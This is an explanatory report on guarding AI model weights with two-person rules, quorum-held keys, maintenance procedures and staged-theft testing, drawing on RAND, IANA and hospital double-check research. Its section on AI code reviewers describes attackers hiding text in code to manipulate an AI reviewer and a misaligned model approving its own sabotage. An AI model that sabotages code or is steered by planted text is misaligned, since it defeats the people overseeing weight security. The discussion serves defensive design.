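Two approvals protect sensitive code only if nobody can force a change through without them. Even then, both approvals may come from compromised laptops rather than from two people. RAND gives this as a reason for its SL4 delay of at least 24 hours. Without the delay, an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it, but only if they hear about it through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

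Temporary permissions also help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party control in which the second person's approval expires automatically and a stolen password does not work without the employee's physical security key. But such a key proves only that somebody touched it, and malware could show the approver one request while submitting another. Approvers of the most sensitive actions should therefore read the request on a separate device.

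Reviewing requests one at a time can also mislead approvers. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, warns of "composition attacks", which combine individually authorized operations to extract data. For example, three requests that look harmless on their own might let a debugging tool read part of a model, save the tool's output to shared storage, and give a contractor access to that storage. The draft raises the problem for operations on AI accelerators, where current hardware has no mechanism to prevent it. Human approvers face it too, so they need to see what the same people and programs have already received permission to do.

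### Keys that need several people

A laboratory can also require several people to act together to release the key that decrypts the weights. The simplest way is to keep the whole key in a hardware security module that works only after, say, three of seven people have inserted their smart cards. An attacker then has to obtain three cards or defeat the module.

Three people can't gather every time a server restarts. They can instead approve a list of the machines and programs that may receive the key, and a key server can apply the list automatically, using the checks that confidential computing provides. The quorum has to meet again only to change the list, export the key or restore it from a backup.

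The backup needs the same protection, because one person with a complete copy could bypass the quorum. Secret sharing solves this by splitting the key into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Here is a 2-of-3 example with a tiny key, the number 11. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, so 17 counts as 0, 18 as 1, and so on. The dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line *y* = 11 + 5*x*. Each holder gets one point on it:

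- Anna gets the height at *x* = 1, which is 16.
- Ben gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 21 and wraps around to 4.
- Chloe gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 26 and wraps around to 9.

The key is the line's height at *x* = 0. If Anna and Ben meet, they can subtract her 16 from his 4 to get −12, which wraps around to 5, the slope. They then subtract the slope from Anna's 16 to move back one step to *x* = 0, which gives the key, 11. Any other pair can also recover it.

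Anna can't learn anything about the key from her point alone. A line through it could have any of the 17 possible slopes, each giving a different key, so every key from 0 to 16 remains equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help her. Real systems use a far larger range of numbers, and they use a curve instead of a line when they need more than two people.

The scheme is weakest when the holders combine their shares, because the computer that combines them briefly has the whole key. Someone who controls that computer can keep a copy.

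Threshold signing avoids this by having the holders use their shares to produce a joint digital signature without reassembling the key. In a toy version with the same numbers, the signature is the key times the message, and the message is 3. The correct signature is 11 × 3 = 33, which wraps around to 16. The key also equals twice Anna's share minus Ben's. So Anna computes 2 × 16 × 3 = 96, which wraps around to 11, and Ben computes −4 × 3 = −12, which wraps around to 5. Their results add up to 16, the correct signature, and neither has shown the other a share. This toy signature would be useless in practice because anyone could divide it by the message to find the key. Some real schemes have the same additive structure, but finding the key from a signature requires a much harder calculation.

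Threshold signing works better for approvals than for protecting the weights themselves. A valid signature on a work order or a software release proves that enough people took part. But a machine that runs the model still needs a usable decryption key, no matter how many people agreed to provide it.

Choosing a signature algorithm needs particular care at the moment. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

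A laboratory designing a new approval system should use the post-quantum standards rather than an older algorithm, and should make the algorithm easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency also urged the ability to replace algorithms easily. Mathematical discoveries do not threaten the kind of secret sharing described above, because a single share contains no information about the key. Threshold signing is only as strong as the signature scheme it uses, and the best-established versions were designed for older algorithms. A laboratory can avoid this problem by collecting an ordinary post-quantum signature from each approver and counting the signatures.

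### One maintenance visit, from request to closure

The sequence below is a proposed design for using the two controls together during a routine repair. It draws on RAND's measures and on the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) wrote for the hardware that protects one of the internet's most important keys. Suppose a storage server in a weight enclave reports that the drive in slot 7 is failing.

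1. A technician opens a work order that names the server, the slot, the replacement part and a two-hour window.
2. Two people who will not attend approve the order. One checks the server's error records, since a technician could invent a fault to get inside. The other checks whether anyone has opened the same machine unusually often. A scheduling program then picks two attendees from different teams.
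3. The key server takes the machine off the list of those that may receive the decryption key. The machine passes its work to others, erases its keys and shuts down. Memory chips can hold readable data for a short time after the power goes off, so the order becomes valid at the door only after a few minutes.
4. The door admits the two named people, together, during the two-hour window. Their order unlocks the cabinet with the faulty server and no other.
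5. One person replaces the drive. The other follows a written script, records serial numbers and stops the work if anything happens that is not in the script.
6. The two account for every part. One drive came in and one goes out, and the old drive's serial number must match the inventory for slot 7. They seal it in a numbered tamper-evident bag for destruction. If anything doesn't match, the order stays open and guards search both people before they leave.
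7. Somebody who did not attend starts the machine and compares its firmware and software with a protected reference copy, which RAND calls a "gold image". If everything matches, the two approvers close the order and the key server puts the machine back on its list.

Withdrawing the keys greatly reduces what the visitors can steal, because they handle encrypted drives and a machine that can't decrypt them. But the servers in neighboring cabinets are still running, with readable weights in memory. If anyone opens another cabinet, the key server should immediately cut off the machines inside it, and those machines should erase their keys and shut down.

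The final software check can detect altered firmware, which a companion could easily miss. It must rely on a measurement that altered firmware can't fake, such as a report signed by a protected part of the chip. The check would not detect a device placed between the processor and memory, like those in the attacks of 2025, because such a device can leave the software unchanged. The companion is the main protection against such a device, but two colluding attendees could still install one without the honest approvers at their desks knowing. Seals on the server and later inspections by a different team would give the laboratory another chance to find it.

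### What makes the controls independent

RAND considers security layers independent if each should remain secure even when attackers have completely undermined all the others. It recommends two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and says testers should attack each one separately. To test a presence rule and an approval system this way, the laboratory could give testers full control of the doors and see whether they can make a machine expose its weights. It could then give them full control of the approval system and see whether they can get one person alone with a server.

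To pass this test, the approvers and the attendees must be different people. An approver who also attends can approve a false repair order and then use it. IANA lets each trusted person hold only one role and bars its auditors from taking part in the controls they audit. Approvers should also have a different manager from the attendees, since a manager who can direct all four people effectively controls the whole visit.

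Joining physical presence to logical authorization also requires separate credential systems for doors and commands, which is difficult because many companies manage both through one central employee directory. An attacker with administrator rights over that directory could register new security keys for two approvers' accounts and use them to approve a work order. The attacker could then add two accomplices to the group allowed into the server hall, and the badge system would copy the change. The accomplices would arrive with working badges and a valid order, and one would steal the drive while the other acted as the required observer. The records would show that staff followed the procedure. If the attacker could use the same accounts to copy the weights over the network, the theft wouldn't require entering the building.

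If physical presence and logical authorization both rely on single sign-on, in which one login works for many systems, a failure of that login system defeats both controls. Ordinary security advice can lead a laboratory into this arrangement. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1 because it leaves fewer login systems to defend, which makes sense for email and most office software.

Assume, for illustration, that a theft has to get past both controls and that each independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. Both then fail 1 percent of the time. If there is also a 3 percent chance that an attacker takes over a directory the controls share, the chance that both fail rises to about 4 percent, and most of that risk comes from the directory.

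The two systems still have to share information about a visit, which they can do safely if the approvers sign the work order and each system checks the signatures against its own list of approvers. An administrator of the door system could then admit the wrong person, but could not give that person a machine with its keys still in place. No administrator should be able to change both lists, and a change to either should need a quorum. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar principle to network encryption, requiring two devices in series from different suppliers so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the data.

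A laboratory that rents data-center space may already have some separation between physical and logical control, because the data-center company runs the door system while the laboratory runs the key server. Neither company's administrators can change both systems unless one company gives the other remote access for convenience.

### The internet's root key as a precedent

IANA has combined physical presence and a quorum since 2010 to protect a key for the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures begins with this key, called the root key signing key. IANA keeps it in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia, and staff and outside volunteers meet about four times a year to use it.

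Using the key takes at least seven people:

| Role | What the person controls | Needed | Minimum available per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The script, and a guard key needed for every deposit box | 1 | 2 |
| Internal witness | Confirmation that each step followed the script | 1 | 2 |
| Safe controller 1 | The combination of the safe that holds the security modules | 1 | 2 |
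| Safe controller 2 | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 | 2 |
| Crypto officer | The key to a deposit box with a smart card inside | 3 | 7 |

The administrator and the witness can enter the safe room only together, and both must be present for as long as anyone is inside. The system administrators who hold the codes for programming the door system can't enter without both of them. A system administrator who reprogrammed the doors would still need the combinations to two safes, which only other people know.

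IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the three crypto officers to stay for as long as the security module is active. It also gives the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, so the PIN adds no protection and security depends entirely on who can reach the cards. IANA uses secret sharing for backups, which requires five of seven other volunteers to combine their shares.

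According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the chance that a dishonest group could assemble is below one in a million if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. A calculation using the minimum staffing in the table supports this. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The chance that all four paired roles include at least one dishonest person is 0.0975⁴, or about 0.009 percent. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. Multiplying the last two figures gives roughly one in three million.

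That result assumes people become dishonest independently, which is doubtful when they share an employer. The people in the four paired roles work for IANA's operator or its parent organization, ICANN. If someone compromised all of them at once, only the crypto officers would remain, and the odds would worsen to about one in 270. IANA therefore recruits the officers from separate outside organizations. AI laboratories could likewise give some of the cards to outsiders, which would also help protect against the laboratories' own leadership.

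IANA streams the ceremonies and publishes the videos, scripts and software. Outside witnesses attend and can object. A laboratory could not publish this much about its server halls, but it could give outside auditors its own recordings and the full list of work orders.

These protections can also lock out authorized people. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff opened the safe room to upgrade a lock and found that one safe would not open. According to the operator's account in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), the lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it set off the safe's defenses against drilling. Meanwhile, the organizers worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. They held the ceremony four days late.

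Davies explained that the designers were mainly guarding against *undetected* access, because IANA can replace the root key if it learns of a theft. Replacement is slow when IANA plans it in advance. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the newest key appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and was due to start signing in October 2026. A laboratory, by contrast, can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them, so it has to stop the theft itself, and seals, films and witnesses help it less than they help IANA.

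The ceremonies are also too infrequent to be a template for ordinary repairs. They suit rare actions with lasting effects, such as creating the master key for a model's weights, authorizing a new data center or changing the list of approvers.

### Emergency overrides

Two months after the safe failed, the pandemic kept the crypto officers from traveling. Four of the seven sent their credentials to substitutes in Los Angeles and took part by video, so they could object to what they saw. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The group signed nine months of material instead of three so nobody would have to meet again soon. Beforehand, IANA revised its rules to permit this and got approval from ICANN's board.

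IANA's rules now go further and let its own staff use the key without the outside officers if the officers can't attend and time is running out. Under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff film the event, make signed statements and drill open the deposit boxes. This is reasonable for the root key because letting the signatures expire would disrupt DNSSEC around the world. Anyone who abused the procedure would also probably leave evidence, and IANA could replace the key.

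A laboratory has a weaker case for an override. An outage may cost it money and anger its customers, but it can usually serve the model from another site. RAND asks SL5 organizations never to break a security policy to restore service. Its example of a violation is connecting an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical problem. An attacker might cause an outage to get staff to do this.

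Emergency powers should therefore mostly restrict access. Any one person should be able to stop a copy, withdraw keys or shut down a machine, but restoring access should always need the full quorum. In a fire, people must be able to leave without waiting for a second badge, so the alarm can unlock the exits, but it should also make the key server withdraw the keys from the hall. Guards should watch for anyone carrying equipment out, since a thief could set off the alarm deliberately.

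Some repairs, such as fixing a coolant leak that threatens a whole row of machines, will still be urgent enough to need an exception. The laboratory can shorten the notice period, but it should still require two attendees and withdraw the keys. It should also alert people outside the operations team at once and require them to review the exception within a day. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An evaluator should ask any laboratory how many exceptions it granted in the past year, who granted them and how many are still open, because a control with a dozen standing exceptions may not protect much.

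### Can an AI system be the second approver?

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, which makes any rule that two people must approve changes harder to follow. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of AI-written changes a day will soon stop reading them. An AI reviewer can read every line at any hour, and may find flaws that a tired person would miss. In its 2025 account, Anthropic said it was using Claude to "augment" the review of routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. One example was re-reviewing small updates to changes that someone had already approved.

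Code that controls access to the weights is different, because the reviewer has to resist deliberate deception. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 percent of malicious changes. An attacker with access to the same model can privately test many versions of a change and submit only one that passes, so the miss rate can rise to nearly 100 percent. A human colleague tested this way might report the attacker to the security team. The attacker might also hide text in the code to manipulate the AI reviewer, and the same text could work on every copy of the model.

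The AI reviewer may not be independent of the author either. If the same model wrote the change, it may overlook the same mistakes twice. If the model is misaligned, it could approve its own sabotage, and Thiergart and colleagues already treat such a model as an insider. Even two models from different companies could have been trained on similar data and share some weaknesses. Anyone who can edit the reviewer's instructions or replace the model behind it also controls its vote.

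On present evidence, an AI reviewer should be able to block a change to code that protects the weights, but its approval should not count toward the two human approvals that RAND requires. The laboratory then benefits from whatever the AI catches, and an attacker who fools the AI still needs both human approvals. Changing the reviewer's model or instructions should also require two human approvals.

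This should not overwhelm the human reviewers if the laboratory also follows RAND's advice to keep the code that touches the weights small and simple. Changes to that code should have their own queue. Without one, the 24-hour delay would achieve little, because nobody is likely to notice one malicious change among a thousand routine ones.

The laboratory must also decide who counts as the author of AI-written code. If an engineer asks a model for a change and then approves the result, the only person who has reviewed the change is the one who wanted it. RAND does not specify whether an author can be one of the two approvers. For code that can release the weights, it is safer to treat the engineer as the author and require approval from two other people.

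## Whether the second person would notice a theft

The person accompanying a technician into the server hall has to watch the work, recognize a theft and report it. Withdrawing a machine's keys before a repair makes this person's vigilance less important, but an inattentive companion may still miss a device hidden in a server. The best measurements of how well people check each other's work come from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before a patient receives it.

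### What hospitals have found

The value of a second check may depend on whether it is independent. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and inspects the syringe without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe, says what is in it and asks the second nurse to agree. The second nurse then tends to see what the first described.

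In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did primed checks on 92.5 percent of these and independent checks on only 36 (1 percent).

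The mandatory checks made no measurable difference. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check than without one, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. When nurses chose to do an optional check, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help, though the nurses who asked may already have been more careful.

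Other hospital studies have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether staff followed the policy. *Evaluating Independent Double Checks* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) examined a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring independent checks for most high-risk drugs. According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, the data covered 37,968 doses over 40 months, and neither errors nor harm to patients changed.

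The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which promotes selective use of independent checks, objects that a shortage of good studies doesn't prove that checking fails. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites a study in which researchers planted errors in medication carts and pharmacy orders, and independent checks found 95 percent of them. It also cites a simulation from *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). In the simulation, double checks caught every wrong vial, while single checks caught 54 percent. But double checks caught only 33 percent of dosing errors, compared with 9 percent for single checks.

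In a later randomized trial, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*) put 82 nurses through simulations with 640 chances to detect a planted error. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 77.7 percent.

That gain is roughly half of what we would expect if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. If each nurse independently misses 33.7 percent of errors, both should miss the same error 0.337², or about 11 percent, of the time, and the pair should catch about 89 percent. Some errors are probably hard for anyone to see. The trial also found evidence of social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task.

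Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0 percent alone and 67.0 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than alone, perhaps because they expected a colleague to catch what they missed.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues from this evidence that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks. It reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This presumably describes each nurse's own performance, because pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone. For a security team, the trial supports the narrower conclusion that a second checker can help, but much less than a calculation that assumes both people are fully attentive would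 suggest.

### How far nursing carries over to server rooms

Unlike a nurse who draws up the wrong dose, a thief is trying to hide the act and can distract the companion, wait until they look away or give a plausible explanation for an odd movement. Thefts are also far rarer than medication errors. A companion could attend repairs for an entire career without seeing a theft, which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

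Other differences make the second person more useful in a server room than in a hospital. Someone pulling out a drive is easier to see than a wrong dose of a clear liquid. The rule may also deter a thief who can't tell whether the companion is paying attention, while honest mistakes can't be deterred. Hospital studies leave out this benefit because they measure only detection.

The detection rates from hospitals therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in a server hall. The studies are better evidence of how people behave under a checking rule. Even with children's safety at stake and a policy that required independent checks, nurses almost always did the check together. A laboratory should expect its technicians to do the same unless the procedure makes that difficult.

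### Sagan's warning about adding people

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* describe three ways backups can make a system less safe.

A backup component can cause a failure that disables everything else. A spare jet engine helps if another engine stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each companion in a server hall is another person with access who might be compromised. A presence rule makes it harder for that person to steal a drive, but they could still describe the alarms to an outsider or lend someone a badge.

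People may also shirk because they expect somebody else to do the work. Two guards know about each other, so their failures may be linked in a way that the failures of two machine parts often aren't. A companion may look at a phone because the hall has cameras and guards search everyone at the exit. The person reviewing the footage may pay less attention because every visitor had a companion.

Finally, people may take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Managers knew that cold weather might impair a rubber seal in the booster rocket, but they approved the launch partly because there was a second seal, which the cold also impaired. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by admitting poorly vetted contractors on the grounds that somebody will always be with them.

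Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the size of these effects matters and that nobody had published data on it. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard reduces effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption.

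| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition subtracts 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, each of two guards is 60 percent effective, so both fail 16 percent of the time (0.4²). The second guard helps even in this more pessimistic model, and protection starts to fall only with the third, so the shirking argument is weaker against a two-person rule than against a large guard force. But the comparison is imperfect, because under a presence rule one of the two people may be the thief. Only the companion is then watching, and might rely on the cameras, the exit search and the guards.

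Bunn's strongest argument for two-person programs is that experienced organizations use them. He notes that those who handle nuclear weapons routinely require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three. These organizations evidently think the extra staff are worth having. But hospitals also required double-checks for decades before anyone measured them properly, so long use is weak evidence that a rule works. Bunn recommended collecting data from realistic exercises, which would also be a better way to find out whether the rule works in a server hall.

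### What people at guarded sites overlook

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites and other guarded organizations. It describes how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee in 2012. They set off several alarms and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. Guards inside heard the hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work that nobody had told them about.

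The guards had become used to false alarms. A new detection system produced ten times as many as the old one, and the cameras they needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. A companion in a server hall could also become used to false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 repair visits a year and companions stop 2 percent of the honest ones because something looks odd, which makes about 40 false alarms a year. If someone attempts a theft once in five years, companions will stop about 200 honest visits for every attempt. They will keep stopping visits that look odd only if a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and never gets them into trouble.

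Noticing a warning sign also doesn't help if nobody reports it or acts on the report. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which 97 percent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried supervisors or coworkers, but their organizations ignored the signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants before Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to.

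Replacing an ordinary companion with a guard might not solve the problem. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Seals are also less reliable than they seem. Researchers defeated all 120 types they studied, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would detect. A laboratory that seals its servers still needs an attentive companion while the servers are open.

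### Why a server room is hard to watch

Much of a theft looks like a repair, because technicians routinely remove drives, replace cables and connect laptops to faulty machines. The only visible difference may be that the thief takes the drive from slot 8 instead of slot 7, or that a replacement part contains an extra chip.

The parts are also small. Some solid-state drives hold several terabytes and are about the size of a stick of chewing gum. A technician leaning into a rack can block the second person's view of both hands, and an open server contains dozens of parts that an untrained person couldn't name. One person can therefore hide a drive while the two are within sight of each other.

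A more skilled companion would be more likely to recognize a theft. A laboratory should therefore hold anyone who watches an open server to NIST's stricter standard, under which the second person must understand the task. But a skilled companion is also more likely to help with the work, and nobody is watching while the companion holds a cable or looks up an error code. The procedure should forbid companions to touch the equipment and require a third person for any job that takes two people to do.

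Replacing judgments with specific comparisons also helps. ISMP describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to catch drugs intended for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15 percent of these errors with a checklist that didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80 percent with one that did. An instruction to watch for suspicious activity is as vague as the weaker checklist. A companion can do more if told to count the memory modules before and after the repair, compare the open server with a photograph, and read the serial number on the drive that comes out.

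The comparison should be independent too. If the technician reads the serial number aloud and the companion ticks a box, a thief can read out the expected number. The companion should type in the number from the drive without seeing the inventory record, and a program should compare the two. This requires little knowledge of servers, but it won't expose a device that looks identical to a genuine part. To detect one, the laboratory needs someone who knows the hardware or an inspection with special equipment.

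A completed checklist is poor evidence that anyone checked. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of hospital research, warns that a record of a double-check doesn't show that it was independent or attentive. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items. Evaluators therefore have to stage a theft to find out whether the second person would notice it.

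### Three tests for a rule in force

Staged thefts are easy to do badly. Bunn and Sagan describe how the contractor that guarded Y-12 cheated on its security exercises for years. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and replaced less prepared guards with better ones. Participants also reported that defenders disabled the sensors that recorded hits, so the defenders could not be "killed". The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance. A laboratory should therefore have people outside the operations team choose the visits for staged thefts at random and keep them secret, and it should not tie anyone's pay to the results.

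Each of these tests examines a different part of the rule:

| Test | What the tester does | What it measures | Successful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked drive | A technician working with the testers pockets a marked drive during a repair | Whether the companion watches closely enough to notice a theft | The companion stops the visit and reports it before anyone leaves the hall |
| Unauthorized device | A tester leaves a harmless device in a rack before an ordinary visit | Whether staff recognize equipment that doesn't belong there | Someone reports the device on the first visit to that rack |
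| Request to step out | The technician asks the companion to fetch a tool or take a call outside | Whether the companion follows the rule under social pressure | The companion refuses, or both people leave, and the companion reports the request |

The marked drive must never have held weights, so that a failed test can't cause a real leak. If the companion misses the theft but guards find the drive at the exit, the laboratory should record a miss for the companion and a success for the search. Otherwise, a good search could hide that nobody in the hall is watching. Bunn and Sagan also warn that realistic tests can endanger the testers, so where guards are armed, someone who knows about the test must be able to stop it immediately.

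The device test measures how well the companion inspects the rack more than how well they watch the technician, because the device is already in place when the companion arrives. To test watching, a technician would have to install the device during a visit. Recording how long a missed device stays in the rack would also be useful. If each visit has a 20 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it goes unnoticed through ten visits is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

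The people who ask the companion to step out should vary in rank, because a companion who refuses a fellow technician may obey a manager. ISMP lists deference to authority and excessive trust among the common reasons that double-checks fail. This is the cheapest of the three tests, and a failure is especially serious because it leaves the technician alone with the machines.

### How many trials are enough

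A few staged thefts can show that a two-person rule is very weak, but showing that it works well takes many more. If the second person misses half of all staged thefts, the chance of catching five in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

Even if companions catch all 20 staged thefts, their true miss rate could be well above zero, because they might have been lucky. If they miss a fraction *p* of thefts, the chance of no misses in 20 independent trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. The evaluator can therefore rule out miss rates above about 14 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't claim with the same confidence that companions would catch 95 percent of thefts.

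| Trials | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

These numbers apply to each test separately, so 20 successes with the marked drive do not show whether companions would refuse to step out. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so 20 tests of the same two companions provide much less evidence than one test each of 20 people. Once the first companion tells colleagues about the marked drive, later results may look better than the laboratory's ordinary performance.

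Most laboratories could sensibly start with five trials of each test, then run at least 20 of each if the first five reveal no serious weakness. A laboratory that wants to claim a miss rate below 5 percent needs 59 marked-drive trials without a miss. In a hall with 250 visits a year, it would have to stage a theft on almost one visit in four, or combine results from several years in which the procedure stayed the same. Frequent testing also helps by giving companions something to find.

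Even a perfect score shows only that companions can catch thefts like the staged ones. A tester who openly puts a drive in a pocket is easier to catch than a spy who has practiced the movement for months. The testers should therefore include people skilled at concealment, vary their methods, and make the thefts harder as companions improve.

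## Where to require the rule and how much risk it removes

A laboratory deciding where to require a presence rule has to compare what a lone visitor could steal from each room with how often somebody has to go in. The rule is a small burden in a room that people enter a few times a year and a much larger one in a hall they enter twenty times a day.

### How often somebody has to go in

Large training clusters break down often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on up to 16,384 accelerators, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. With eight accelerators to a server, that is about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, lower figure for Meta of 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, for a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. Newer chips don't necessarily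 fail less often. A cluster of 504 recent Nvidia accelerators had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers, although 17 events are too few to prove much.

Many interruptions don't require a visit. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and another in which restarts could resolve 73 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repairs ranging from software reboots to power cycles to handing the machine over to the vendor, and the first two rarely need anyone in the room. Raw failure counts can therefore overstate how many visits are needed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a ByteDance system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 accelerators. That is about 350 a day per 1,000 servers, too many for most to have been hardware repairs.

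Hardware failure rates are a better guide. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If the percentage refers to servers, a hall with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day. Meta's newer rate gives a similar result, with about 22 of 29 daily interruptions involving hardware. But Salpekar and colleagues also estimate one failure every 18 minutes at this scale, or 80 a day, so a laboratory should plan for the possibility of several times more visits.

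One failure can also take several visits. According to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a technician in Google's data centers reseats or replaces the suspected part, and the machine goes back for testing. If it fails again, the technician tries another repair. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. The paper's diagnostic system cut average repair time by 18.3 percent on one type of machine. Such a system could also help a companion, because it identifies the suspected part before anyone opens the server.

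New hardware needs the most attention. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 accelerators during their initial deployment, roughly 12 times Meta's newer rate per accelerator. A laboratory could postpone the presence rule until it loads the weights, but it would then have to inspect the machines for devices planted during installation. Halls that serve users may need fewer visits than their failure counts suggest. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports that most failures in a cluster of 918 accelerators over 18 weeks left the accelerators usable, and few required a reset.

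If each visit takes an hour, 8 to 21 visits a day require 8 to 21 hours of a companion's time. About five employees can cover one post around the clock, so five to ten could probably accompany every repair in the large hall. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of 100,000 accelerators. Finding enough people who can pass the vetting and recognize a suspicious repair may be harder than paying them.

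### Which rooms to cover

The visit numbers below are illustrative. For storage and accelerators, they apply IBM's failure rate to 100 storage servers and 12,500 accelerator servers.

| Where the rule applies | What a lone visitor could gain | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with master keys or the equipment that enforces egress limits | Access to the keys for many copies, or a way around the limit | 10–20 |
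| Storage for weights and checkpoints | Drives, which are readable if the thief can also get the keys | 24–60 |
| Halls where accelerators hold decrypted weights | Readable weights, given the right equipment and access | 3,000–7,500 |
| The whole site, including offices | Unlocked terminals, research secrets and passwords | Continuous use |

The rule should apply first to rooms that hold master keys, because they need few visits and one undetected visit could undermine the protection of every copy of the weights. The equipment that controls the network boundary and the equipment for the servers' management network should have the same priority. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive tier, because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

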